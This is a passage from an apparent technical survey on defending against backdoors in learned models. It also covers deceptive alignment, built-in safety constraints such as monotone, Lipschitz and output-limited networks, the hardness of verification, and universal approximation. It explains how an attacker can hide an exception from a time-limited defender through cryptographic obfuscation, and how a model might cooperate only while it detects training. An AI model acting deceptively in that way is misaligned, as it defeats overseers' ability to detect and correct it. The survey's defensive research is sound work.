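No better defence would work in this case. The attacker takes 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, spreads D almost evenly over 999 of them, puts the small remainder on the last, and picks f by giving the 999 random labels. When the randomly drawn trigger is one of the 999, the attacker flips its label, and the class is certain to contain the resulting function. The defender sees random labels whether or not one has been flipped.

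The coin toss in step 4 makes the percentages look better than they would be in use. If real triggers turn up once in a million inputs, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, which the proof permits, would mean 10,000 false alarms for each trigger. That may be tolerable if a false alarm has only a minor consequence, for example a second look by a slower system, but an operator who had to handle each one by hand would soon stop paying attention.

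Christiano and colleagues also analyse an alternative to the vote. The defender picks another function from the class at random, with a strong preference for functions close to f′, and checks whether the two agree at x′. This needs one draw instead of many votes, and its guarantee is weaker only by a logarithmic factor. In both methods, the defender replaces a suspicious function with a more typical one that behaves almost the same. Both work because a small class contains few ways to agree with f almost everywhere and still disagree at a given random point.

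### Defenders with limited computing time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time, so the theorem shows only that the defender has enough information. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

An efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, provided ε is small enough. The defender replaces the slow prediction method with an efficient learner and votes as before. This works for halfspaces, for example, because linear programming can find one that fits the data. The trigger comes from D, like every other input, so the defender avoids the open problem that blocks learning halfspaces with the option to abstain.

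Some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. One example is a class of random-looking functions, each with a single exception written openly into its description. No efficient learner can predict such a function from examples, but a defender can read the description and see whether x′ is the exception. Christiano and colleagues call this example "somewhat contrived" and offer decision trees as a more natural case where defence takes less work than learning.

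A decision tree tests one bit of the input at a time. Each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. If inputs are uniformly random, each new bit tested halves the share of inputs that continue down a given path, so a leaf 17 tests deep receives one input in 131,072. A tree has to test many bits to make an exception for a very rare input. The defender therefore runs the tree once on x′ and rejects if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

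If the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the defender can reject any input that reaches a leaf 17 or more questions deep. Less than 0.8 percent of random inputs reach such a leaf, which limits false alarms. Because the attacker chose f before the trigger was drawn, the trigger has a better than 99 percent chance of reaching a shallower leaf in f. If it also reached a shallow leaf in f\*, the two paths would depend on at most 32 bits, so at least one in 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) would reach both leaves. The two trees would disagree on all of those inputs, as they do on the trigger. If ε is one in ten billion, that is more disagreement than the rules allow. So when the trigger reaches a shallow leaf in f, it must reach a deep leaf in f\*, and the defender rejects it.

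This defence needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree. But the proof assumes uniformly random inputs. In real data the bits are related, so a deep leaf isn't necessarily rare. A leaf 17 questions deep may receive a fifth of all inputs because the earlier answers determine most of the later ones.

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it looks at how the function arrives at its answer. Such a defence is harder to find for formulas built from AND and OR. A natural idea is to check whether any part of the formula receives a combination of signals that would be rare on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. It differs from a simple two-variable formula on just one input, yet each of its gates receives every possible combination of signals at least one time in eight. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that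 switches on for only a tiny share of inputs, so a defender might succeed by rewriting the formula before checking it.

### The obfuscation barrier

For general circuits, a defender can have enough information to succeed but far too little time to use it. Consider circuits that read 256 bits and take a billion bits to describe, so their VC dimension is at most a billion. If f\* differs from f on a single input and all inputs are equally likely, then by the theorem a defender with unlimited time would fail with probability below 10^−66.

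Christiano and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time defender can do little better than guess against the class of polynomial-size circuits, even when f\* and f disagree on only one input. The proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. One is a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse, which most modern cryptography also relies on. The other is an efficient obfuscator, a program that rewrites a circuit without changing its behavior, in such a way that nobody can efficiently tell which of several equivalent circuits was the original. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions.

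ARC regards circuits as about as expressive as neural networks, so the result is relevant to any proposal to make large networks safe by limiting their size. Limiting size bounds the VC dimension, but once the permitted circuits are big enough to support obfuscation, a low VC dimension relative to ε no longer helps a defender who has to finish in a reasonable time. The result is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every backdoor in a large network is this hard to detect.

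Circuits of logarithmic depth fall between decision trees and general circuits. Their longest path from input to output grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them. Christiano and colleagues asked in 2024 whether they are still efficiently defendable, and no answer seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest recent work, *Pseudorandom Functions in NC1 from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026), gives new constructions of functions that such circuits can compute but that look random to any efficient observer. This adds to the evidence that the class is hard to learn, but it doesn't settle whether the class is efficiently defendable, because a class can be hard to learn and still easy to defend.

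### When the attacker picks the input

An attacker can deliberately choose a rare input that causes harm, rather than wait for it to occur by chance. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) allow for this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. They assume that nature supplies the data and that the true answers are close to some simple function, but they don't restrict the model to a simple class. It can be anything, as long as it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few random samples.

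Under these conditions, a user can remove the effect of a backdoor without finding it. *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), explains the idea with a faulty calculator that gives wrong sums for a few unknown pairs of numbers. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number r, has the calculator add x + r and y − r, and repeats this with new values of r. The most common result is almost certainly right, even if an attacker has tampered with the sum of x and y, because the user never enters that pair directly and the calculator is nearly always correct on random pairs.

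Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to true answers that are close to linear functions or polynomials of real-valued measurements. For the linear case, the defender runs the model at random points on lines through the input, extrapolates to the input itself, and takes the median. The guarantee covers every input, including one chosen by an attacker, but it can be loose. In the basic version, the permitted error is multiplied by 20n, where n is the number of measurements. With 100 measurements, a model that is accurate to within 0.001 on almost all inputs gives answers guaranteed only to be within 2 of the truth. In a later version in the same paper, the error grows more slowly if the noise in the true data isn't malicious.

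These methods depend on knowing that the truth has a simple form, which is far from obvious for the tasks people give to language models. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any property like the one that makes the calculator trick work.

### Models that behave well only in training

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, a problem that might arise without any attacker. An advanced AI system might cooperate while it detects signs that it is in training, and stop cooperating when those signs are missing. In the analogy, D is the distribution of training inputs, f is a fully cooperative model, f\* is the deceptive one, and x\* is an input on which f\* stops cooperating.

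ARC's companion post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* gives a reason to think ε would be small enough for the theorem to favour the defender. If the two models disagreed often during training, training would correct the deceptive one. The post assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which for neural networks is similar to the VC dimension d. Disagreements that escape correction would therefore have to be rare compared with 1/d. If we take d to be 8 billion for a network with 8 billion parameters, the theorem guarantees 98.5 percent confidence when the models disagree on at most one input in 8 trillion.

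The analogy fails because defence in the game depends on the trigger being drawn at random from D. For deceptive alignment, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, "there is no such restriction". The trigger would depend on how the model works out whether it is in training, and it need not resemble a random draw from D. It might be a date later than any in the training data. Such a date has probability zero under D, so the theorem gives no assurance about it.

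The majority vote is a poor defence against deceptive alignment. It trains new models on the suspect model's answers and assumes they will lack the exception. But if ordinary training produced a deceptive model the first time, similar training may do so again, and all the new models could then vote the same way. ARC has a similar worry about other methods that replace a model with a more typical one. Reasoning about goals works in many situations, so a preference for general solutions might favour the deceptive model over the cooperative one.

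Mechanistic defences could transfer better, because they look for the computation that produces the exception. If a defender could identify the part of a network that detects when it is not in training, it wouldn't matter how the trigger arose. Christiano and colleagues think this is worth pursuing but say they lack examples. Their decision-tree check is still far from a method for large networks.

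The obfuscation barrier also applies only loosely, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as a cryptographic obfuscator's output. But people already find trained networks very hard to understand, so an exception could stay hidden in one without cryptography. Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. In *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hilton (2024) points out that the attack on circuits uses a secret key, and that a defender who knew the key could win. Hilton suggests examining the training data and the model during training to see when an exception appears. ARC proposes versions of the game that would test this idea, for instance by letting the defender see the attacker's computations.

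Practical detectors have done well on some backdoors that researchers planted. In tests reported in *Watch the Weights* (2025), a method that analyses the weights of fine-tuned language models caught every use of a backdoor, with few false alarms. The result on circuits is consistent with this, because it concerns an attacker who knows the defence and designs the exception to evade it. These tests also don't show how such a detector would perform on an exception that arose in ordinary training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose another detector that needs no knowledge of the trigger, but still describe hidden behaviours as difficult to find without knowing what to look for.

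## Which safety properties can be built into every function in a class?

Quite a few properties of single outputs can be built in, and engineers already rely on some of them. To build in a property, engineers design the network so that it holds for every setting of the weights.

For example, a learned controller might run a patient's insulin pump. Once an hour, it reads the patient's blood sugar and a few other measurements, then sets the infusion rate for the next hour.

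### Monotone networks

A function is monotone in an input if raising that input while holding the others fixed never lowers the output. An insulin pump controller that is monotone in blood sugar never delivers less insulin because the reading is higher.

Most networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple non-linear function, the activation, which acts on each sum separately. If every weight is zero or positive, raising an input cannot lower any of the first sums. If the activation also never decreases as its input rises, then raising a network input cannot lower any value in the later layers, including the output. Training can proceed as usual, because the learner can adjust an unrestricted number w and use |w| or w² as the weight.

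Monotonicity lets one test cover many inputs. Suppose engineers test the trained controller at a low blood sugar reading of 4 mmol/L and it gives no insulin. A monotone controller must then give none at any lower reading, as long as the other measurements stay the same. If it is monotone in those too, a single test at 4 with the others at their highest values covers every case with a reading of 4 or less. An ordinary network could pass the same test and still give a full dose at 3.9.

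*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) points out that ordinary training can produce a non-monotone network even when the training data are perfectly monotone. Penalties for decreasing behaviour don't guarantee monotonicity either, according to Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, because developers usually apply them only at the training examples.

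Restricting the weights can exclude more functions than the designer intended. The most common activation, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU networks with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions. A convex controller could raise the rate faster and faster as blood sugar climbs, but it could never level the rate off once it had begun to rise. Sartor and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with at least four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function as closely as desired, including those that level off.

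Particle physicists use monotone networks at LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The method comes from Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*. They start with a network g whose output changes by at most λ when any one input changes by 1, and add a term for each input i that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ Σ x_i.

The slope of g in each input is at least −λ, so the slope of f in the chosen inputs is at least 0.

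LHCb's detector produces too much data to store, so software selects in real time which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. An ordinary network learned to reject particles that had travelled unusually far before decaying, because most such cases in its training data were false signals. Physicists especially want to keep these cases, since an undiscovered long-lived particle would look similar. The monotone network kept them, though its overall success rate on known particles was a few percent lower. LHCb chose it as the main selection algorithm for the Run 3 data-taking period.

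*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes similar networks for a later stage of the selection. These also kept more of the far-travelling particles than an ordinary network did, but the share they kept fell at the longest distances. The networks were monotone in only some inputs, and at those distances the other measurements could look much more like false signals. Similarly, a pump controller that is monotone only in blood sugar may give less insulin at a higher reading if another measurement has also changed.

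### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if, for all inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖.

The output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. If a pump controller has L = 0.5, a sensor that reads 1 mmol/L too high can raise the rate by at most 0.5 units an hour.

For a yes-or-no decision, a network usually computes a score and answers yes if the score is positive. Suppose its Lipschitz constant L is 1 and the score is 0.3. Any input change smaller than 0.3, including one an attacker picks, moves the score by less than 0.3, so the score stays positive and the answer stays yes. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that once L is known, finding the guarantee for a given input takes a single run of the network. Designers can keep L at or below 1 by keeping each layer's constant at or below 1, because L is at most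 the product of the layers' constants.

Requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 excludes less than it appears to. Kitouni and colleagues observe that dividing a classifier's score by its Lipschitz constant gives a classifier with constant 1 that makes the same decisions. If the old constant was 1,000 and the old score 0.3, the new score is 0.0003, and the guarantee covers only input changes smaller than that. Every function in the class therefore has a guarantee, but training determines how large a change it covers. Stability also doesn't imply correctness, since an alarm that never goes off is perfectly stable but misses every emergency.

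Image classifiers can still perform reasonably well under this restriction. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee for input changes of size 1 rose by up to 8 percent over earlier Lipschitz models.

Lipschitz bounds have reduced accuracy much more in language models. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) tested them on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Standard transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant, so the researchers first had to modify the design. Their 145-million-parameter model with a bound of 10 reached 21.2 percent accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4 percent for an ordinary transformer. To match the ordinary model, they had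 to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is too large to guarantee anything useful.

Multiplying the layers' constants gives a pessimistic bound. A hundred layers that can each double a change have a combined bound of 2^100, about 10^30, even if no real input triggers the worst case in every layer. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with the astronomical bound and 148,480 in the ordinary model. The first model may well be stable in practice, but the bound doesn't prove it.

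### Outputs limited to an allowed set

A designer can also restrict the output directly. Suppose the pump must never exceed 5 units an hour. If v is the raw number that the network computes, a final layer can set the rate to

u = min(5, max(0, v)).

No weights, training data or sensor readings can then produce a rate above 5.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, extend this to several outputs at once and to limits that depend on the input. Their limits have the form b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high, where y is the list of outputs, and the matrix A and both limits may vary with the input. The final layer takes the raw output v and returns

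y = v + A⁺[ReLU(b_low − Av) − ReLU(Av − b_high)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Because AA⁺ is the identity matrix, each quantity in Av that was outside its limits moves to the limit it broke, and the others don't change. For example, if the first output must be at least as large as the second, the layer turns a raw output of (3, 5) into (4, 4). This works for any weights, as long as the limits don't contradict each other and the rows of A are linearly independent, which means A can't have more rows than the network has outputs. Min and Azizan also proved that if the original networks can approximate every function of some kind, the networks with the extra layer can approximate every function of that kind that obeys the limits.

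To see what the limits cost in practice, Min and Azizan trained controllers to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles.

| Controller | Cost (lower is better) | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 421.92 | 157.62 |
| Network with a penalty for violations | 480.10 | 6.92 |
| HardNet | 518.85 | 0 |
| Conventional safe controller | 948.32 | 0 |

HardNet's cost was 23 percent higher than the ordinary network's, but the ordinary network broke the limits badly. The penalised network's violations were small and may not have been collisions, because the limits left some margin around the obstacles. In another test, networks had to learn a curve from examples that covered only part of its range. The limits reduced the mean squared error from 1.85 to 0.16 because they carried correct information about the rest of the curve.

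### The pump over a whole day

The limit of 5 units an hour holds for every function in the pump's class. One of them gives 5 units every hour regardless of the readings, which adds up to 120 units a day. If the patient can safely take only 60 units a day, this controller is dangerous even though it never exceeds the hourly limit.

The designer can make the limit depend on past doses. Let s be the total over the previous 23 hours, and cap the next hour's dose at min(5, 60 − s). The doses in any 24 consecutive hours then total at most 60 units, again for every function in the class. This holds only if s is correct. If a nurse restarts the pump and the counter resets to zero, or connects a second pump, the patient can receive more. The pump also calculates units from volume, so if the bag is double strength, a dose it records as 5 units is actually 10.

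With a model of the patient, the hourly limit can also bound what happens inside the body. Suppose the patient starts with no insulin from the pump and clears a fifth of whatever is present each hour, so that

insulin next hour = 0.8 × insulin now + dose.

In this model, a higher insulin level now or a larger dose never leads to a lower level later. The controller that always gives 5 units therefore produces the highest levels of any in the class. It raises the level towards 25 units but never above, so no controller in the class can take the patient above 25. If illness cuts clearance to a twentieth of the insulin per hour, the bound rises to 100.

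Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, apply the same kind of reasoning to far larger systems. They study systems that are monotone over time, such as traffic networks in which more cars now never means fewer later. They also assume that adding to any quantity in an unsafe state can't make the state safe. They proved that under these conditions every safe system has a monotone "barrier certificate", a function that is low in the starting states, high in the unsafe ones, and can't climb from low to high as the system runs. Their method trains a monotone network as the certificate. Because both the system and the certificate are monotone, checking the certificate requires only the boundaries of finitely many regions. The method certified an oscillator network with 13,659 state variables.

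The second assumption holds when the danger is too much insulin, but it fails when a patient has too little, because adding insulin then makes an unsafe state safe. Alavi and colleagues assume that the system is monotone but do not test this assumption, and their proof applies to the real system only if the simulator they query matches it.

### Why checking a finished network is hard

With these constructions, designers avoid a search that can take far too long. Each ReLU in a network is either on or off for a given input. The network is linear and easy to check once we fix which ReLUs are on, but 300 ReLUs allow up to 2^300 combinations.

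No known method avoids this explosion in every case, because a small network can encode a logic puzzle. Take a formula such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", with m clauses joined by "and". Give the network one input x_i between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each clause c, let s_c be the sum of the inputs for its plain variables, plus 1 minus the input for each negated one. The network computes

T = Σ_c [1 − ReLU(1 − s_c)] − Σ_i [x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1)].

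Each clause adds at most 1 to T, and adds exactly 1 when s_c is at least 1. The second sum is zero if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. So T reaches m only if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true. A program that could always determine whether T stays below m could therefore decide whether any such formula can be made true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

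A problem that is hard in general can still have easy cases. For example, the pump's limit of 5 follows from its final layer alone, no matter how complicated the earlier layers are.

### Rice's theorem

For programs in general, checking can be impossible as well as slow. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and some don't.

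The proof relies on Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M and then opens a valve. The new program opens the valve if and only if M finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program ever opens the valve could also determine whether M finishes, so no such algorithm exists.

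This argument works only if the class contains the new program for every possible M. The boiler's threshold rules include no such programs, and neither do pump networks of a fixed size. The property "never above 5 units an hour" is also trivial in Rice's sense for the pump's class, because every network in that class has it.

### Building AI from operations that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue from Rice's theorem that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems from a small set of operations that provably have the desired property and keep it when combined. They also want every system to reach a final state within a limited number of steps.

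Halting is a suitable property to build in because if two operations each finish, running one after the other also finishes. Chaining two monotonic functions likewise gives a monotonic function, but not every useful property is preserved when functions are combined. For example, two controllers that each give at most 5 units an hour can together give 10 if both feed the same patient.

An ordinary network always halts because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input has L bits, one can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and use a "judge" program to check whether each output is acceptable. For a pump with three 10-bit measurements, this takes about a billion runs, which is feasible. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 24,576 bits, so no computer will ever try every possible input. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest running the judge on each output as it is produced and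 replacing any unacceptable output with a harmless one. The pump's final layer does something similar.

A language model finishes computing each token, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never stop. One remedy in the paper is a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of steps. Another is a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any reward, which guarantees halting according to the paper. The counter restricts the class because it stops the system whatever the weights are. The penalty is only an incentive to stop, and a badly trained system may not respond to it.

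Melo and colleagues also overstate what follows from halting when they write that once it is decidable, so are other properties, including alignment. That conclusion also requires a limit on the length of inputs. For any program M, we can write a second program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and opens the valve if M has finished by then. This second program halts on every input, but it keeps the valve shut for all n only if M never finishes. No algorithm can therefore decide, for every program of this kind, whether it is safe.

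Even with short inputs, guaranteed halting only makes checking possible. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't make a system aligned. For example, a pump program that gives 5 units an hour for a day would halt on schedule, but only after delivering 120 units.

### The verification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, combines these hardness results with a limit on testing. The paper considers procedures that pass or fail an AI system, and argues that no procedure can have all three of these virtues:

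- soundness: it never passes a misaligned system
- completeness: it never fails an aligned one
- tractability: it finishes in polynomial time.

A verification procedure can combine any two of soundness, completeness and speed. For example, exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time, while a procedure that passes everything is complete and fast but not sound.

Half of Agarwal's argument assumes a class rich enough for the hardness results to apply, so it doesn't cover sufficiently restricted classes. For ReLU networks, Agarwal relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties is NP-complete, and on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP. For systems that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, but notes that language models with fixed context windows and finite precision aren't such systems.

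The other half assumes that, for any finite set of test inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned one give the same answers on all of them. A tester who sees only those answers must treat the two alike, and so either pass the misaligned system or fail the aligned one. This limits testing from outside, but developers can also read the weights. In the paper's own example, the class consists of threshold rules that output 1 above some number θ between 0 and 1, and a rule counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests may fail to tell a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06, but anyone who can read θ can check alignment with a single comparison, which is sound, complete and fast.

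Agarwal also applied a fast, sound checker to a small trained network. The checker certified boxes covering up to 49 percent of the region where the property was supposed to hold, but was inconclusive on the region as a whole. This is weak support for the trilemma because the network had only 95 percent accuracy on a test grid, so the property may not have held throughout the region.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion and extends it to finite hardware. The extension covers all finite configurations taken together, but for a single machine with fixed memory, a long enough search would always find the answer.

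### Rulebooks for programs

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) describes a hypothetical gatekeeper that reads each program an AI agent writes and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook of permitted programs, and every program the rulebook covers must come with evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

No such rulebook can allow exactly the programs that never perform some forbidden action, for the same reason that underlies Rice's theorem. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. That program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. A rulebook of forbidden programs can be complete, however, because running a program until it performs the action proves that it breaks the rule. For the rule "always answer eventually",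 neither kind of rulebook can be complete.

Every sound rulebook also leaves out some safe program about as long as the rulebook's own checking code. That program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound rulebook can't permit such a program, so the search never ends and the program is safe. A time limit on programs makes their safety decidable, because a checker can run each one until time is up. But Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program.

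The theorems assume that the agent writes in a language that can express any computation, with no bound on running time. They also assume that the rule concerns visible behaviour and that every permission needs checkable evidence. The theorems describe the worst case, which may be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Watching each program for 128 steps caught every one that the study could confirm was unsafe. These results may not apply to an agent trying to get past the gatekeeper, because it wouldn't write programs at random.

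Pérez-Acle also shows how restriction avoids the problem. The gatekeeper can admit a narrower class that contains every program it must admit and none it must refuse. A tiny example is the class of two-instruction programs that load a number and return it. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs before they run in an operating system's kernel, applies this principle by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe.

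Such a restriction also excludes some safe programs, and the share it excludes can grow quickly as programs get larger. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a simple kind with three, four or five states, and admitted only those that didn't contain the forbidden action. This rule admitted 71.9 percent of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

### Properties that designers can state

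All these guarantees start from a property stated in terms of inputs and outputs, such as "never above 5 units an hour". "Never harms the patient" concerns an outcome, so guaranteeing it also requires a model of the patient. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty with their filter is defining the judge. For a chatbot that must not mislead its users, it is far from clear what a judge simple enough to reason about would look like. Goals are even harder to specify this way, because two systems with different goals can give the same outputs on every input anyone has tried.

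## Do universal approximation theorems make restriction pointless?

Universal approximation theorems don't make restriction pointless, although people often quote them as proof that a neural network can compute anything. The theorems apply to the set of networks of every size, but a designer trains a network of one particular size. They do rule out useful guarantees that hold for every network in that set, unless the networks' design imposes some other limit.

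### The classical theorem

Consider networks with a single hidden layer of N neurons, which compute

G(x) = Σ_j α_j σ(y_j · x + θ_j), for j = 1 to N.

Here x is a list of n measurements, each between 0 and 1. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the measurements, adds an offset θ_j and applies the activation σ, and the output is a weighted sum of the results. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed that σ is continuous, approaches 0 for very negative inputs and approaches 1 for very large ones. The theorem is then:

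for every continuous function f on the unit cube and every ε > 0, there exist a number N and weights such that |G(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

With one measurement, a network can approximate a continuous function by adding up steps, because a neuron with a very large input weight produces nearly a step. Suppose the correct rate for the insulin pump rises smoothly from 0 to 5 units an hour as blood sugar rises. A staircase of 50 steps, each 0.1 units high, can stay within about 0.05 units of the correct rate, and 500 steps can stay within about 0.005. Cybenko's proof covers any number of measurements. It derives a contradiction from the assumption that sums of neurons cannot approximate some continuous function, so it doesn't show how to find the weights.

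Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the theorem to every continuous activation that is bounded and not constant. Some condition on σ is necessary, because if σ is a polynomial of degree d, then G is a polynomial of degree at most d, however many neurons it has. Later work showed that polynomials are the only continuous activations for which the theorem fails, so it covers ReLU networks too.

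Yes-or-no decisions are harder to approximate because a continuous function can't jump from 0 to 1. Cybenko proved that a network can make the total volume of misclassified inputs as small as desired, but noted that this result "does not guarantee their location". A second construction is more useful for safety because it limits where mistakes occur. For any closed danger region D and any distance ε > 0, some network correctly classifies every point in D and every point farther than ε from D, so its only mistakes are false alarms within ε of D. The family therefore contains classifiers that miss no point in D, though training may not find one.

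### The version for transformers

A transformer turns a sequence of n tokens, each represented by d numbers, into another such sequence. It does this with a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer that moves information between tokens and a feed-forward layer that then processes each token separately. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that for every continuous function on a bounded region of such sequences, and every ε > 0, some transformer comes within ε of it. Each block can have as few as two attention heads of size 1 and four hidden neurons, and only the number of blocks has to grow.

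Their proof builds a huge lookup table:

1. Divide the region into cubes of width δ, and use feed-forward layers to round each input to a corner of its cube.
2. Use attention layers to give each token a number that identifies both the token and the whole sequence around it.
3. Use more feed-forward layers to convert each such number into the required output.

This takes on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) blocks. For ten tokens of four numbers each and a δ of 0.1, that is about 10^41 blocks. Yun and colleagues show that no construction can use substantially fewer parameters in the worst case if all we know about the function is that it is continuous.

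Their theorem also measures distance as an average over the region, so the transformer may still be far off on a small set of inputs. According to Abbasi and Hooshmand's 2025 survey, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures*, later researchers proved closeness at every input, and others showed that a single attention layer can be enough. The survey describes universality guarantees as often "silent on optimization", meaning they don't establish whether training would find the right weights.

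### The order of the quantifiers

Let H_N be the set of functions that networks with N neurons can compute. In the classical theorem, N depends on the target function f and the error tolerance ε, so the theorem is about the union of H_1, H_2, H_3 and so on. The much stronger claim that one N works for every f and ε is false for ordinary networks.

For example, the graph of a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of N neurons has at most N bends, so at most N + 1 straight pieces. Let f be a zigzag that goes back and forth between 0 and 1 in N + 2 strokes. To stay less than 1/2 away from f, the network's output would have to rise on every upward stroke and fall on every downward one, which takes at least N + 2 pieces. Every function in H_N is therefore wrong by at least 1/2 somewhere. Cybenko suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

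The theorem also applies only inside the bounded region. Suppose a network approximates the ideal boiler controller for pressures from 0 to 20 bar. Adding another neuron, M σ(k(x − 25)), with a very large k changes the output by almost nothing up to 20 bar and by almost exactly M at 30 bar. The approximation up to 20 bar is as good as before, whatever M is, so the designer can't infer from it what the controller will do at 30 bar.

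### Counting the functions of a real network

A network with W parameters of b bits each can represent at most 2^(bW) functions, one for each setting of its parameters. There are 2^(2^k) yes-or-no rules for inputs of k bits, so the network can represent all of them only if bW is at least 2^k.

The network with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 128 billion bits, which is already too few to represent every yes-or-no rule when k is 37. If its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, a three-token prompt takes 51 bits. To represent every yes-or-no rule for such prompts, the network would need about 17,600 times as many bits.

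So every network that runs on a real computer has a restricted class, and that class leaves out almost all conceivable rules. This is little use for safety, because counting the rules doesn't tell us which ones are missing, and most of the missing ones are patternless tables of answers that nobody could describe briefly. A harmful rule can be as simple as "shut off only at 15 bar", and there is no reason to expect that a large network can't represent it.

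The counting bound appears not to apply to networks with some unusual activations. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) proves that networks of a fixed size that use sine and arcsine can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Shen and Yang (2021), in *Deep Network Approximation*, give a construction that uses a different activation, 11 layers and a width of 36d(2d + 1), where d is the number of input measurements. For three measurements, the width is 756. *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity* (2026) reduces the number of hidden neurons to d + 1 and proves that fewer are not enough.

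Like the earlier rules based on sin(ax), these constructions assume exact real numbers. *On Explicit Super-Expressive Approximation for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that fixed-size networks need larger or more precise parameters to become more accurate. If each parameter is limited to b bits, the counting bound applies again, whatever the activation. According to the same paper, most activations in practical use don't have this approximation power even with exact numbers.

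Limited precision alone doesn't end universality, though. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that use the rounded arithmetic of real computers. It proves that, with ReLU and many other common activations, such networks can exactly represent any function from floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs if they are large enough. The counting bound therefore needs a limit on both size and precision.

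### A safe function with one exception

Although universality doesn't make every function available to a fixed network, it does have a worrying consequence for the unlimited family. Let g be any safe continuous function and x₀ any input. Choose a small radius r and a large number M, and define

f(x) = g(x) + M · max(0, 1 − ‖x − x₀‖₁ / r),

where ‖x − x₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the measurements. This adds a narrow spike to g. At a distance of r or more from x₀, f equals g, and at x₀ it is higher by M. Since f is continuous, some network comes within ε of it everywhere. That network is within ε of the safe function outside the small neighbourhood, but differs from it by at least M − ε at x₀.

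With ten measurements and a radius of 0.1, the neighbourhood takes up about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the unit cube. The chance that at least one of a billion random test points would land in it is about one in 35,000.

A universal approximation theorem implies that if a continuous function breaks a safety property by a clear margin, some network in the family breaks it too. But the family also contains a close approximation of every safe continuous function, so the theorem doesn't suggest that a trained network is more likely to be dangerous than safe.

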